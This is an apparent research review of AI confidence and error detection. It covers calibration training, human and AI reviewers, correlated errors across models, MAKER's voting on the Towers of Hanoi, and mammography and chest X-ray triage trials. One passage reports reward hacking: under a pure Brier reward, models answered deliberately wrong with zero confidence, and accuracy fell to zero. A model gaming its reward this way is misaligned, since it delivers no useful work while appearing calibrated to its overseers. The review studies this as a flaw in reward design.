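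The improvement carried over to three other sets of trivia questions. Park and colleagues also taught the smallest model a set of invented facts, about half of which it could then recall, and applied ESMA using only real trivia. Its yes and no replies about the invented facts became considerably more informative about which ones it could recall. The model can't have learned from existing text which of these facts people usually know, so this is good evidence that ESMA draws on something about the model's own memory.

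Training a model to decline questions doesn't necessarily teach it to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Park and colleagues also tested R-Tuning, which teaches a model to refuse questions beyond its knowledge. R-Tuning did very well on the abstention measure it was designed for, but the model's accuracy fell from 43% to 21%, and the model became slightly more likely to claim knowledge of questions it got wrong than of those it got right.

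An AUROC of 0.75 is also not high for trivia. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports that, without special training, a DeepSeek model scored 0.956 and a Claude Sonnet model scored 0.937, on 99 questions each. But the DeepSeek model made only nine errors. Both models also gave their confidence along with an answer, while Park and colleagues asked for confidence without showing the model any answer.

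*Know When You're Wrong* trained Qwen3-4B in three ways on the same data, which covered seven tasks and the model's judgements of its own answers. Supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce example outputs, raised the average AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, left it almost unchanged at 0.809, and a method that learns from pairs of better and worse outputs lowered it to 0.785. All three methods improved accuracy. The test questions came from the same seven benchmarks as the training data, so the results don't show how the methods would do on other tasks.

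The same paper used confidence to decide when the model should look up documents before answering a trivia question. After supervised fine-tuning, looking things up for 58% of questions gave 95% of the benefit of always doing so. The original model's lookup rate was harder to adjust because nearly all its confidence figures were close to 0 or 1. It looked things up for 25% of questions with a confidence threshold of 0.1, and for only 31% with a threshold of 0.9.

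The evidence for agents is more mixed. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained agents to state how likely they were to succeed. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, the AUROC at individual steps rose from 0.517 to 0.689. But the untrained agent's token probabilities already gave 0.741, so the training may have taught the agent to report information that was already available to anyone with access to those probabilities. For whole tasks, the changes in AUROC ranged from −0.008 to +0.098, and none was clearly different from zero.

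### Rewarding accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually rewards only correct answers. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) finds that this makes calibration worse, and proposes to subtract a Brier score from the reward. With $y = 1$ for a right answer, $y = 0$ for a wrong one, and stated confidence $c$, the reward is

$$y - (c - y)^2.$$

If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is highest when the confidence is $c = p$, where it equals $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. This increases with $p$, so the reward still favors the answer most likely to be right.

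Small changes to the formula can remove that reason. If the reward is the negative Brier score alone, an answer with probability $p$ of being correct has an expected reward of at best $-p(1-p)$, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence receives the maximum, 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) tested this reward on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Calibration error fell to 0.5%, but accuracy fell to zero. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns of a similar problem with a logarithmic penalty, under which an honest attempt with a 10% chance of success receives −0.23 on average and a deliberately wrong answer receives 0.

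A high AUROC can hide a milder version of this, because wrong answers are easy to flag if the model no longer attempts to answer correctly. On one set of questions in the reward comparison, the formula above gave an accuracy of 42% and an AUROC of 0.67. Another reward gave an AUROC of 0.88 but an accuracy of only 23%.

Even a sound reward can improve calibration while worsening discrimination. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested three methods with such rewards on maths problems. The Brier score and calibration error improved during training, but AUROC got worse. The models initially tended to state the same few confidence figures, so they rarely tried different ones on the same question, which left little variation for the reward to act on. When supervised training was used first to spread out the figures, the models tried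 twice as many different values, and all three scores then improved.

### Consistency in place of truth

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, examined what models learn from this training. They trained ten small open-weight models, each together with a simple predictor, to estimate the probability that model would give to the right option of a multiple-choice question. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test questions came from topics left out of the training.

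By the usual standard, the training worked. Before it, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of 0.04 with that probability. Afterwards, the predictor's output had a correlation of 0.73. But Yax and colleagues also compared the output with the consistency of the model's answers, which they define as

$$1 - \frac{H}{\log M},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the $M$ options. It is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if the model always picks the same one.

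In one Qwen model, trained confidence on medical questions correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. On arithmetic, the correlations were 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy. This is probably because the arithmetic test questions closely resembled the training questions, while questions from a new medical specialty were less similar to the training data. When models trained on arithmetic were tested on science and medicine, their confidence followed consistency. Across more than 38,000 test questions, confidence was closer to accuracy on questions similar to the training data and closer to consistency on less similar ones.

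Confidence that tracks consistency can't flag errors that a model makes consistently. Suppose a model gives 97% probability to one of four options and 1% to each of the others. Its consistency is 0.88 whether the favoured option is right or wrong, because the formula doesn't use the correct answer. Yax and colleagues point out that a model can learn a falsehood from its training text as firmly as a fact, and the two may then be indistinguishable in its internal signals. In the medical test, the predictor never gave a chance of success below 25%, the rate expected from random guessing. The model did much worse than that on many questions because it kept choosing the same wrong option.

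The predictor could do better on questions close to the training data. A correlation of 0.99 on arithmetic is possible only if it gave low confidence to most of the sums that the model reliably got wrong. Yax and colleagues compare the predictor to an outside observer who has learned from watching the model which kinds of question it fails. This knowledge is useful but doesn't extend to kinds of question the observer hasn't seen. Their experiments covered only multiple-choice questions answered without reasoning, so models that work through a problem first may behave differently.

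### Models built to give probabilities

Decision models, which choose among fixed options and give a probability for each, are a commercial attempt at useful confidence. Freyer and colleagues compared 13 of them on 1,273 medical exam questions. Jev, whose developer TypeSafe describes its training method as "Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions", shared the highest AUROC with another model. Solar Decide was much weaker:

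| | Jev | Solar Decide |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 88.3% | 82.6% |
| AUROC | 0.901 | 0.811 |
| Answers given a probability of at least 90% | 877 | 1,017 |
| Average probability of those answers | 98.2% | 97.9% |
| Errors among them | 15 (1.7%) | 110 (10.8%) |
| Share of all the model's errors | 10% | 50% |

An operator who looked only at the probabilities would expect about 2% of either model's high-confidence answers to be wrong. That is about right for Jev, but Solar Decide makes five times as many errors. A stricter threshold would only partly solve the problem. If the operator accepted only 69% of Solar Decide's answers, the same share as for Jev, about 8% of those would still be wrong, assuming normal curves as before.

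The comparison shows that a commercial model can discriminate well on exam questions, but it does not show that its training is the reason. Freyer and colleagues had no version of Jev without that training, and the models they compared also differ in size, data and design. Jev discriminated much less well on the difficult diagnoses mentioned earlier.

Ordinary language models were mostly more accurate. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 96.9% of the questions correctly, so its error rate without a gate was 3.1%. Under the same assumption, it would need an AUROC of only about 0.72 to match Jev's 1.7% error rate at the same coverage.

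### Too little training, or errors that training can't reach?

Discrimination may have lagged behind accuracy simply because few developers trained for it. According to *Beyond Binary Rewards*, nearly all successful reinforcement learning for reasoning has rewarded only correctness. In *Know When You're Wrong*, reinforcement learning barely changed AUROC, while a short round of supervised fine-tuning raised it noticeably. The ALFWorld result and Kumaran's comparison of stated confidence with token probabilities both suggest that models often have useful information that their stated confidence doesn't reflect. Training should be able to bring most of that information into their stated confidence.

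But lack of effort can't be the whole explanation, because models trained for discrimination still miss many errors. ESMA brought models of three sizes to almost the same AUROC, about 0.75, from quite different starting points. That could be a limit of the method, but we would also expect it if a large share of errors looked just like right answers inside the model. The results of Yax and colleagues support the second explanation more directly, because their predictors were trained with the right answers as the target and still relied on consistency when the subject was new.

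Neglect probably explains why stated confidence is worse than it needs to be, and consistent errors explain why even trained confidence is still well short of perfect. If so, training may help frontier models less than the small models in most of these experiments, because consistent errors probably make up a larger share of a frontier model's remaining errors.

Confidence training looks most promising for an operator with a steady supply of similar, graded tasks, such as insurance claims of a few standard types. With those, the model can learn to flag even some of the errors it makes consistently, as it did in arithmetic. But the operator could also use the same graded examples to teach the model the right answers, which would remove the errors instead of flagging them. Confidence training is therefore most useful for weaknesses that are easy to recognise but hard to fix, such as multiplying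 large numbers without a calculator.

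## Can people, tests or other models pick out the errors instead?

Augmentation relies on a reviewer to catch the model's errors. People catch some, but professional reviewers missed more than half of the planted errors in two studies. Software tests and proof checkers can do far better on what they cover. A second model helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first.

### What users can tell from an explanation

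Most people who use a chatbot see no confidence figure, so they judge an answer by the text around it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well they do this. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers computed each model's confidence from its token probabilities. Then 122 people read the questions with the models' explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

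| Model | AUROC of the model's confidence | AUROC of users' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The users did only slightly better than guessing, although the models' token probabilities contained a good deal of information about which answers were wrong. Users also trusted the models too much. For GPT-3.5, their expected calibration error was about 0.29. (The paper's printed formula for AUROC gives no credit for ties, which are probably more common among people's round numbers than among token probabilities. If the researchers applied it literally, the real gap is smaller.)

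A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but no better at telling whether it was correct. AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". Both figures are lower than in the first experiment, probably because the wording was unrelated to the model's actual confidence.

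To estimate the effect of wording that matches a model's confidence, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the trials in which the two happened to match. Users' calibration and discrimination both improved in those trials. Nobody used a chatbot designed to match its wording to its confidence, but the result is believable because people responded strongly to the phrases. However, the improvement depends on the model's own confidence, so when a model is confident in a wrong answer, matched wording would make that answer sound certain.

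On the multiple-choice questions, participants also chose an answer themselves, and they kept the model's answer 82% of the time. When they changed it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. These figures imply that they rejected about 22% of the model's wrong answers and 14% of its right ones. So they were slightly better than chance at spotting errors, but didn't know enough to correct them. Matched wording didn't improve their answers either.

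### Reviewers with expertise

Few of these participants were experts. In *EduPanel* (2026), education experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, with errors planted in some of the ratings. The experts' level of agreement with each output distinguished correct outputs from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.77, far above the 0.6 of the chatbot users. But they disagreed clearly enough to count as catching an error in only 44% of the planted cases, and they disputed 10% of the correct outputs. They revised their own ratings about as often after a correct output (17%) as after a wrong one (21%), so some apparently noticed a problem without acting on it.

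Physicians may catch even fewer errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors.

Suppose the experts from *EduPanel* review 1,000 outputs from a model with 90% accuracy. They find 44 of the 100 errors and dispute 90 correct outputs. Even if they fix every error they find, 56 remain, and accuracy rises to 94.4%. That is a real improvement, but the experts are far from being able to separate right outputs from wrong ones perfectly, as a simple picture of augmentation assumes.

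AI advice can also make people less willing to admit ignorance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) asked participants six film questions that were hard for people and likely to make the chatbot fabricate an answer. Only some participants could consult the chatbot, and its advice reduced "I don't know" answers even when the advice was wrong and participants were rewarded for accuracy. A person who would otherwise have abstained may therefore pass on the model's guess.

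*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) describes a similar example from consulting. Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a task that looked ordinary but that the AI handled badly. Consultants with AI finished faster than those without it, but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. This looks like over-reliance, but Lijo notes that participants in an experiment lose little if they get something wrong, so even someone who knew the AI's true error rate might not have bothered to check.

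### Why rarer errors get less attention

A sensible reviewer checks less carefully as a model improves. Lijo models this with a reviewer who takes $\kappa$ minutes on average to find an error that is there. After $V$ minutes of looking, the chance of still having missed it is $e^{-V/\kappa}$. Let $q$ be the chance that the output contains an error, $R$ the minutes needed to repair one that the reviewer finds, and $c$ the minutes lost later to one that gets out. The total expected cost is

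$$V + q\left(1-e^{-V/\kappa}\right)R + q\,e^{-V/\kappa}\,c.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $V$ to zero gives

$$q\,e^{-V/\kappa} = \frac{\kappa}{c-R}.$$

The left side is the chance that an output goes out with an error, and the right side doesn't depend on the model's error rate. If an error takes 5 minutes to find and 10 to repair, and missing it loses 600 minutes, this chance is 0.85%. When the model is wrong 10% of the time, the reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on each output. If the error rate falls to 2%, about 4 minutes is enough, but 0.85% of outputs still go out wrong. A better model saves the reviewer time, but the final work doesn't get more accurate until the model's error rate drops below 0.85% and checking stops.

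This assumes that the reviewer knows the error rate. In the same example, a reviewer who believes errors are a tenth as common as they are saves about 12 minutes per output but lets through ten times as many errors. After counting the time lost to those errors, the net loss is 33.5 minutes per output.

Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer that checked nine figures in each AI-written brief against company filings. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they really were, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. The experiment didn't involve people, but research on human vigilance, summarised in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), suggests that even people who are trying get worse at detecting a signal as it becomes rarer and as they watch for longer.

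False alarms are a further problem because they make up a larger share of reviewers' objections as the error rate falls. At a 10% error rate, about one in three of the *EduPanel* experts' objections would concern a real error. If they judged outputs the same way at a 1% error rate, only about one in 23 would. Reviewers whose objections are nearly always wrong have good reason to object less, but they will then miss more of the remaining errors.

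### Errors on questions that look easy

Checking only the outputs that look difficult saves effort but misses some errors, because models still fail some tasks that people find trivial. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents Google's benchmark for such failures, which has 544 questions in 136 families of four closely related ones. One question shows a picture and asks how many of the coffee mugs in front have no steam rising from them.

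The five best of the 18 models tested got 96% to 98% right on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and all four versions of a question to get credit. All five could solve every family of question versions at least some of the time. A reviewer who saw one of these models answer a question correctly could therefore be only moderately confident that it would get the next similar question right.

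Errors in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that the most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path in an image (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). Extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text.

The exam doesn't measure how often models fail easy questions in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries, and where a failure would look absurd. The exam does show that a question's difficulty for people is a poor guide to whether a model got it right.

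People can also catch these errors well if they look. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six models in July on visual tasks such as counting regions in a picture. The best, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6% of them, while three people averaged 96.1%. The difficulty is knowing that such a seemingly trivial answer, among hundreds of others, needs checking.

### Tests, schemas and proofs

Some checks don't need anyone to guess which outputs are doubtful, because a program can examine every output at little cost. *The augmentation-automation boundary is discrimination not accuracy* rests its case for automation on checks of this kind:

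- A unit test runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one.
- A schema check confirms that data has the right form, for instance that an invoice record has a date and that its total is a number.
- A proof checker, such as the program Lean, confirms that each step of a formal proof follows from the axioms and from earlier steps.

The model's confidence does not affect the result of such a check. A sorting function that returns 3, 1, 2 fails the test, however confident the model was that it works. The check also doesn't depend on the model's training data, so an error that the model repeats every time is as easy to catch as an occasional one.

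However, the check covers only what somebody wrote into it. Suppose the test for a sorting function confirms only that the output is in ascending order. A function that always returns an empty list passes, because an empty list is never out of order. A second test, that the output contains the same items as the input, would catch this error. Even then, the tests cover only the inputs somebody thought to try.

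A schema check is weaker still, because it can detect a missing total but not a wrong one. If an invoice is for \$1,400 and the model records \$4,100, the record has the right form and passes the check.

Proof checkers come closest to certainty, because a proof covers every case rather than a sample. But the formal statement may not match what its author intended. Someone who wants a guarantee that a program never overspends a budget might accidentally assume both that the budget is positive and that it is zero. No budget satisfies both assumptions, so any conclusion follows from them, and the checker will correctly accept a proof of a worthless guarantee. A person still has to read the definitions and the theorem, although these are usually much shorter than the proof.

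Expected answers can be wrong too. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports a manual review of language models' apparent errors on a range of benchmarks. On most of the benchmarks, wrong labels or badly written questions caused the majority of these apparent errors. A test built from an unchecked answer key will sometimes reject good work, and may accept bad work that repeats the key's mistake.

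### When repeating a check helps

Imperfect checks can add up to a good one. Suppose a check accepts a correct output with probability $\alpha$ and a wrong output with probability $\beta$. If a share $a$ of the model's outputs are correct, the odds that an output is correct start at $a/(1-a)$. After $k$ independent checks have all accepted it, the odds are

$$\frac{a}{1-a}\times\left(\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\right)^{k}.$$

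Each acceptance raises the odds only if $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$. A check that accepts everything, or accepts at random, has $\alpha = \beta$, so repeating it does not change the odds.

If a model is 90% accurate, the odds that a given output is correct start at 9 to 1. A mediocre check might accept 95% of correct outputs and half of the wrong ones. One acceptance would raise the odds to 17 to 1, or a 94.5% chance of being correct, and three acceptances would raise them to 62 to 1, or 98.4%.

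The word "independent" matters a great deal here. It means that, among wrong outputs, one check's mistake makes another's no more likely, and the same for correct outputs. If the second check always repeats the first one's verdict, its acceptance adds nothing. In practice, checks usually lie somewhere between. If a share $s$ of wrong outputs would fool every check, the odds can never exceed

$$\frac{a}{(1-a)\,s}.$$

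With the same model and $s$ at 10%, there are at most 90 correct accepted outputs for every wrong one, so at least 1.1% of accepted outputs are wrong however many checks the operator adds.

A majority vote shows the same dependence. Suppose each of three checkers judges 80% of outputs correctly, whether the outputs are right or wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

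$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896.$$

If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is right 80% of the time, as one checker would be. For 1,000 outputs from the model with 90% accuracy, this gives:

| Rule for accepting an output | Errors accepted | Correct outputs rejected | Error rate among accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One checker accepts | 20 | 180 | 2.7% |
| Two of three accept, independent mistakes | 10 | 94 | 1.3% |
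| Two of three accept, identical mistakes | 20 | 180 | 2.7% |
| All three accept, independent mistakes | 1 | 439 | 0.2% |

A majority vote isn't always the right rule, even when the checkers are independent. Suppose each of three checkers accepts 95% of correct outputs but also 60% of wrong ones. Although each has some discrimination, a majority vote would accept 65% of the wrong outputs, more than a single checker does. Requiring all three to accept would cut that to 22% and let through 86% of correct outputs. Error rates this high are realistic, because many human and AI reviewers miss more than half of the errors they are looking for.

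### Models that check other models' work

AI reviewers vary widely in how many errors they find. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested systems on 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71 and the worst found 30. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in papers on astrophysics and machine learning. The two best systems found 61% to 81% of them, and two open-weight models built for reviewing found less than 3%.

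The best of these systems had higher catch rates than the human experts, though the tasks were different. A high catch rate alone doesn't show discrimination, since a reviewer that objected to every sentence would catch every error. Litvak didn't measure false alarms. *To Err Is Human* (2025) measured both catches and false alarms for an AI checker of AI research papers. The checker found 60% of 90 planted mistakes, and when researchers reviewed 316 problems it had flagged in published papers, 263 (83%) were genuine. Such a list is incomplete but still very useful to someone deciding what to re-read.

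Several AI reviewers together can find more errors than one can alone. All of Litvak's systems combined found 93 of the 100 errors, because some caught errors that others missed. A majority vote would have lost much of this benefit, since it would drop any error that only one or two systems found. Combining every system's objections keeps those errors, but it also combines the false alarms.

The seven errors that no system found were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found a similar weakness in AI judges of clinical notes. Five kinds of remedy, including more votes, different wording and a prompt rewritten by an optimiser, all moved the judges along "the same weak curve". The judges caught more omissions only by raising more false alarms, as happens when one changes a threshold without improving discrimination. The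 physicians in Biro's study caught omissions about as often as other errors, so a person may usefully complement an AI judge here, even if neither is very good.

### Mistakes that models share

Different models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions from a Stanford leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, they picked the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

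Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors with one another, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. This makes it harder to use one leading model to check another. It also fits the earlier point that close calls tend to disappear first as models improve, since the remaining errors may be ones that the available text would lead any model to make.

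Kim and colleagues also used some of the models as judges. A judge marked an answer as correct if it matched the judge's own answer, so it accepted any mistake the two models shared. As a result, the judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially ones from the same company. They understated the accuracy of stronger models, because they marked correct answers as wrong when they had got the question wrong themselves.

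More recent results also suggest that models tend to make the same errors. *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, a visual benchmark from October 2026, sorted 8,573 failed attempts by cause. On tasks that five or more models failed, typically 80% of the failures had the same cause. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, worse than the best single model's 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 98% of the time.

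The legal study concludes that reliability must come from better models or from giving models source documents, not from consensus. This is right about majority votes but too pessimistic about using disagreement to flag possible errors. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, so accepting an answer only when all 15 agreed would let through wrong answers on at most 1.6% of the questions. Whether that is useful depends on how often all 15 agree, which the published figures don't show. If they agreed on half of the questions, up to 3.2% of the accepted answers could be wrong.

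### A million steps without an error

The most striking success of repeated checks is MAKER, the system described in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025). It solved the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three pegs without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes $2^{20}-1$, or 1,048,575, moves, and MAKER made every one correctly using GPT-4.1-mini, a small model.

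MAKER chose each move by a vote among repeated answers from the same model. *The augmentation-automation boundary is discrimination not accuracy* mistakenly attributes MAKER's result to "a deterministic oracle" at every step, meaning a program that could tell whether the move was right. If MAKER had used such a program, its result would support the note's case for outside checks.

The system works as follows:

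1. Each call to the model covers a single move. The prompt contains the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and asks for the next move and the resulting position.
2. The system discards any reply that is too long or has the wrong format.
3. It keeps asking until one answer has three more votes than any other, and then passes that answer's position on to the next step.

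The second step uses a fixed rule, but the rule checks only the form of a reply, not whether the move is right. Before the run, the researchers used the known solution to estimate the model's error rate and decide how large a lead to require, but they didn't use it to correct moves during the run.

If the model gives the right move with probability $p$ and has one wrong alternative, the right move wins the vote with probability

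$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}},$$

where $k$ is the required lead. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, a single answer per step would almost certainly fail within a few thousand moves. A lead of two gives a 35% chance of getting through all 1,048,575 moves, and a lead of three gives 99.9%.

These figures assume that the model errs only occasionally at each step. If it preferred a wrong move at even one step, more votes would make failure more likely. With a 40% chance of picking the right move, the right move wins a vote that requires a lead of three only 23% of the time. MAKER succeeded because the puzzle apparently contains no such step for this model. In a trial on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, the model never got the same step wrong twice. The full run did contain a few unusually hard steps, one of which took 18 rounds of voting.

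The error rate was around 1 in 1,000 for short replies but rose to about 1 in 10 once a reply passed roughly 700 tokens, so length was a useful sign that a particular reply was wrong. Discarding long or badly formatted replies reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

MAKER relies on agreement among repeated answers, which is a form of the model's own confidence. It is therefore evidence against the claim that automation without review needs an outside check wherever models are generally poor at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. But it needed a task that Meyerson and colleagues could divide into steps where the most common answer was nearly always right. They supplied the strategy in the prompt, and the steps were all much alike. They acknowledge that tasks may be harder to divide this way when the model has to come up with the plan itself,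 and that a single step with an abnormally high error rate can make a long process fail.

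## What happened where AI was allowed to settle some cases alone?

Some of the best evidence on gates in practice comes from radiology. In breast screening and chest X-ray reporting, specialists are scarce, many scans are normal, and software can score each scan for signs of disease. A hospital can give low-scoring scans less human attention, or none. The results are mostly good, but in most studies a radiologist still looked at every scan.

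A program that called every mammogram normal would be right more than 99% of the time but would find no cancers, so discrimination is the measure that matters here. Discrimination means the same thing as it does for language models if we treat "normal" as the output for every scan and a low risk score as high confidence in that output.

### One radiologist instead of two

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial used AI to decide which scans needed two readers. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Scans that the software failed to score got standard double reading.

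The software was calibrated to give each score to about a tenth of scans. The trial team set the threshold at 10 because cancer is much more common at that score. In earlier studies of the same version, 87% to 90% of screen-detected cancers were in scans that scored 10.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reported the final results and added interval cancers, which are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. The interval cancer counts are from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

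| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. The drop in interval cancers could be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. But even an 18% increase is within the 20% limit the team set in advance for calling the new method no worse.

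MASAI tested reduced human review rather than automation. About 92% of scans in the AI group had one reader instead of two, but a radiologist still read every scan. The trial also can't separate the effect of the AI's sorting from that of its other help. Radiologists saw every risk score, and on scans scoring 8 or more they could turn on marks that highlighted suspicious areas. These aids may explain more of the extra cancers detected than the sorting does.

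### What the remaining reading finds

An earlier safety analysis shows what might happen if low-scoring scans had no reader at all. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, broke down the first 39,996 women in the AI group by score:

| Risk score | Scans | Cancers found | Scans read per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 6 | 5,077 |
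| 8 to 9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10, but not flagged as extra high | 2,385 | 72 | 33 |
| Flagged as extra high | 490 | 136 | 3.6 |

Counting pairs across these four groups gives an AUROC of about 0.95. This figure is somewhat inflated because it includes only cancers that radiologists found, and they had seen the scores. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a retrospective study, gives 0.928 for a screening AI with interval cancers included. Both figures are well above the usual range for language models on realistic factual questions.

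If nobody had read the scans scoring 1 to 7, the programme would have left 76% of its scans unread and missed six of the 244 cancers it found. Lång and colleagues assume a reading rate of 50 scans an hour, so finding each of those six cancers took about 100 hours of reading. By the cost rule for gates, the reading is worth doing if missing a cancer is worse than using 100 hours of radiologists' time. A country with a severe shortage of radiologists might reasonably decide differently from one with plenty.

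The true number of visible cancers in this group may be higher than six. Lång and colleagues expected radiologists to be less inclined to recall a woman after seeing a low score. They wanted this effect because it reduces false alarms, but it could also lead a radiologist to dismiss a real cancer.

High scores were much less reliable than low ones. Only 28% of the scans flagged as extra high had a cancer that the radiologists confirmed. Radiologists were told to recall all these women except for obvious false positives, and they recalled 39% of them. So an AI that is safe enough to clear scans alone may still be a poor choice for recalling women alone.

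### An AI that decides only the clear cases

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues gave an early description of the case-by-case method, which they call decision referral, in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (2022). Their AI gives each scan a score between 0 and 1. It classes scans below a lower threshold as normal and scans above an upper threshold as suspicious, and a radiologist decides the rest.

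The team had 1.2 million past scans from eight German screening sites. They trained the AI on scans from six sites, set the thresholds on other scans from those sites, and tested the system at the remaining two. Used alone, the AI found 84.6% of cancers, against 87.2% for the average radiologist, and raised more false alarms. But when the AI decided only the clear cases and a radiologist read the rest, together they found more cancers than the radiologist alone and raised fewer false alarms.

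The lower threshold controls how many scans the AI clears. The table shows four settings at the two new sites, with the upper threshold unchanged:

| Target share of cancers kept above the lower threshold | Normal scans cleared by the AI | Cancers found by AI and radiologist together | Normal scans correctly left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 73.8% | 88.3% | 95.2% |
| 97% (main setting) | 63.0% | 89.8% | 94.3% |
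| 98% | 53.1% | 90.7% | 93.7% |
| 99% | 44.5% | 91.0% | 93.3% |
| Radiologist alone | none | 87.2% | 93.4% |

At the main setting, the AI would clear roughly 3% of cancers as normal. The combination still performs better overall because the AI uses the upper threshold to catch cancers that one radiologist missed and a second one found.

This is good evidence that a system with lower average accuracy than a person can improve on that person's results if its confidence is informative. It is weaker evidence of how the system would affect patients, because Leibig and colleagues simulated it on old scans and assumed that radiologists would accept every AI decision. Their data contained no interval cancers, which means that the AI was never tested on a cancer that both original readers had missed. Vara, the company that developed the AI, funded the study.

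In the simulation, the AI handles the clear cases without a radiologist. The proposed product would instead fill in a normal report for a radiologist to confirm, and show a warning only if the radiologist was about to call a suspicious scan normal.

### Chest X-rays without a radiologist

Full automation has gone furthest with normal chest X-rays. Oxipit's ChestLink has European approval to report normal X-rays without a radiologist. This is still illegal in the UK, where a human operator has to sign off every report (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026, *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*).

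Some hospitals and clinics already use similar software with less independence. *Real-World Performance of Autonomously Reporting Normal Chest Radiographs in NHS Trusts* (Smith, Naunton Morgan and colleagues, 2023) describes an algorithm that has run as decision support in Somerset since December 2022. *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences* covers a Singapore clinic where radiologists still report every X-ray, but family doctors can act before the report arrives if the AI has classified the X-ray as normal.

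The best recent hospital test is a silent trial, in which the AI assessed every X-ray but its results didn't affect care. Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, ran a commercial product on 63,083 X-rays from five NHS hospital sites over 12 months. It classified 12,422 of them (20%) as normal. After setting aside 412 cases in which other software had mislabelled the radiologist's report, expert reviewers found 31 clinically significant misses. The published miss rate of 0.05% is a share of all the X-rays. The rate is 0.25%, or one in 400, among the X-rays classified as normal, which no radiologist would have seen if the AI had settled them alone.

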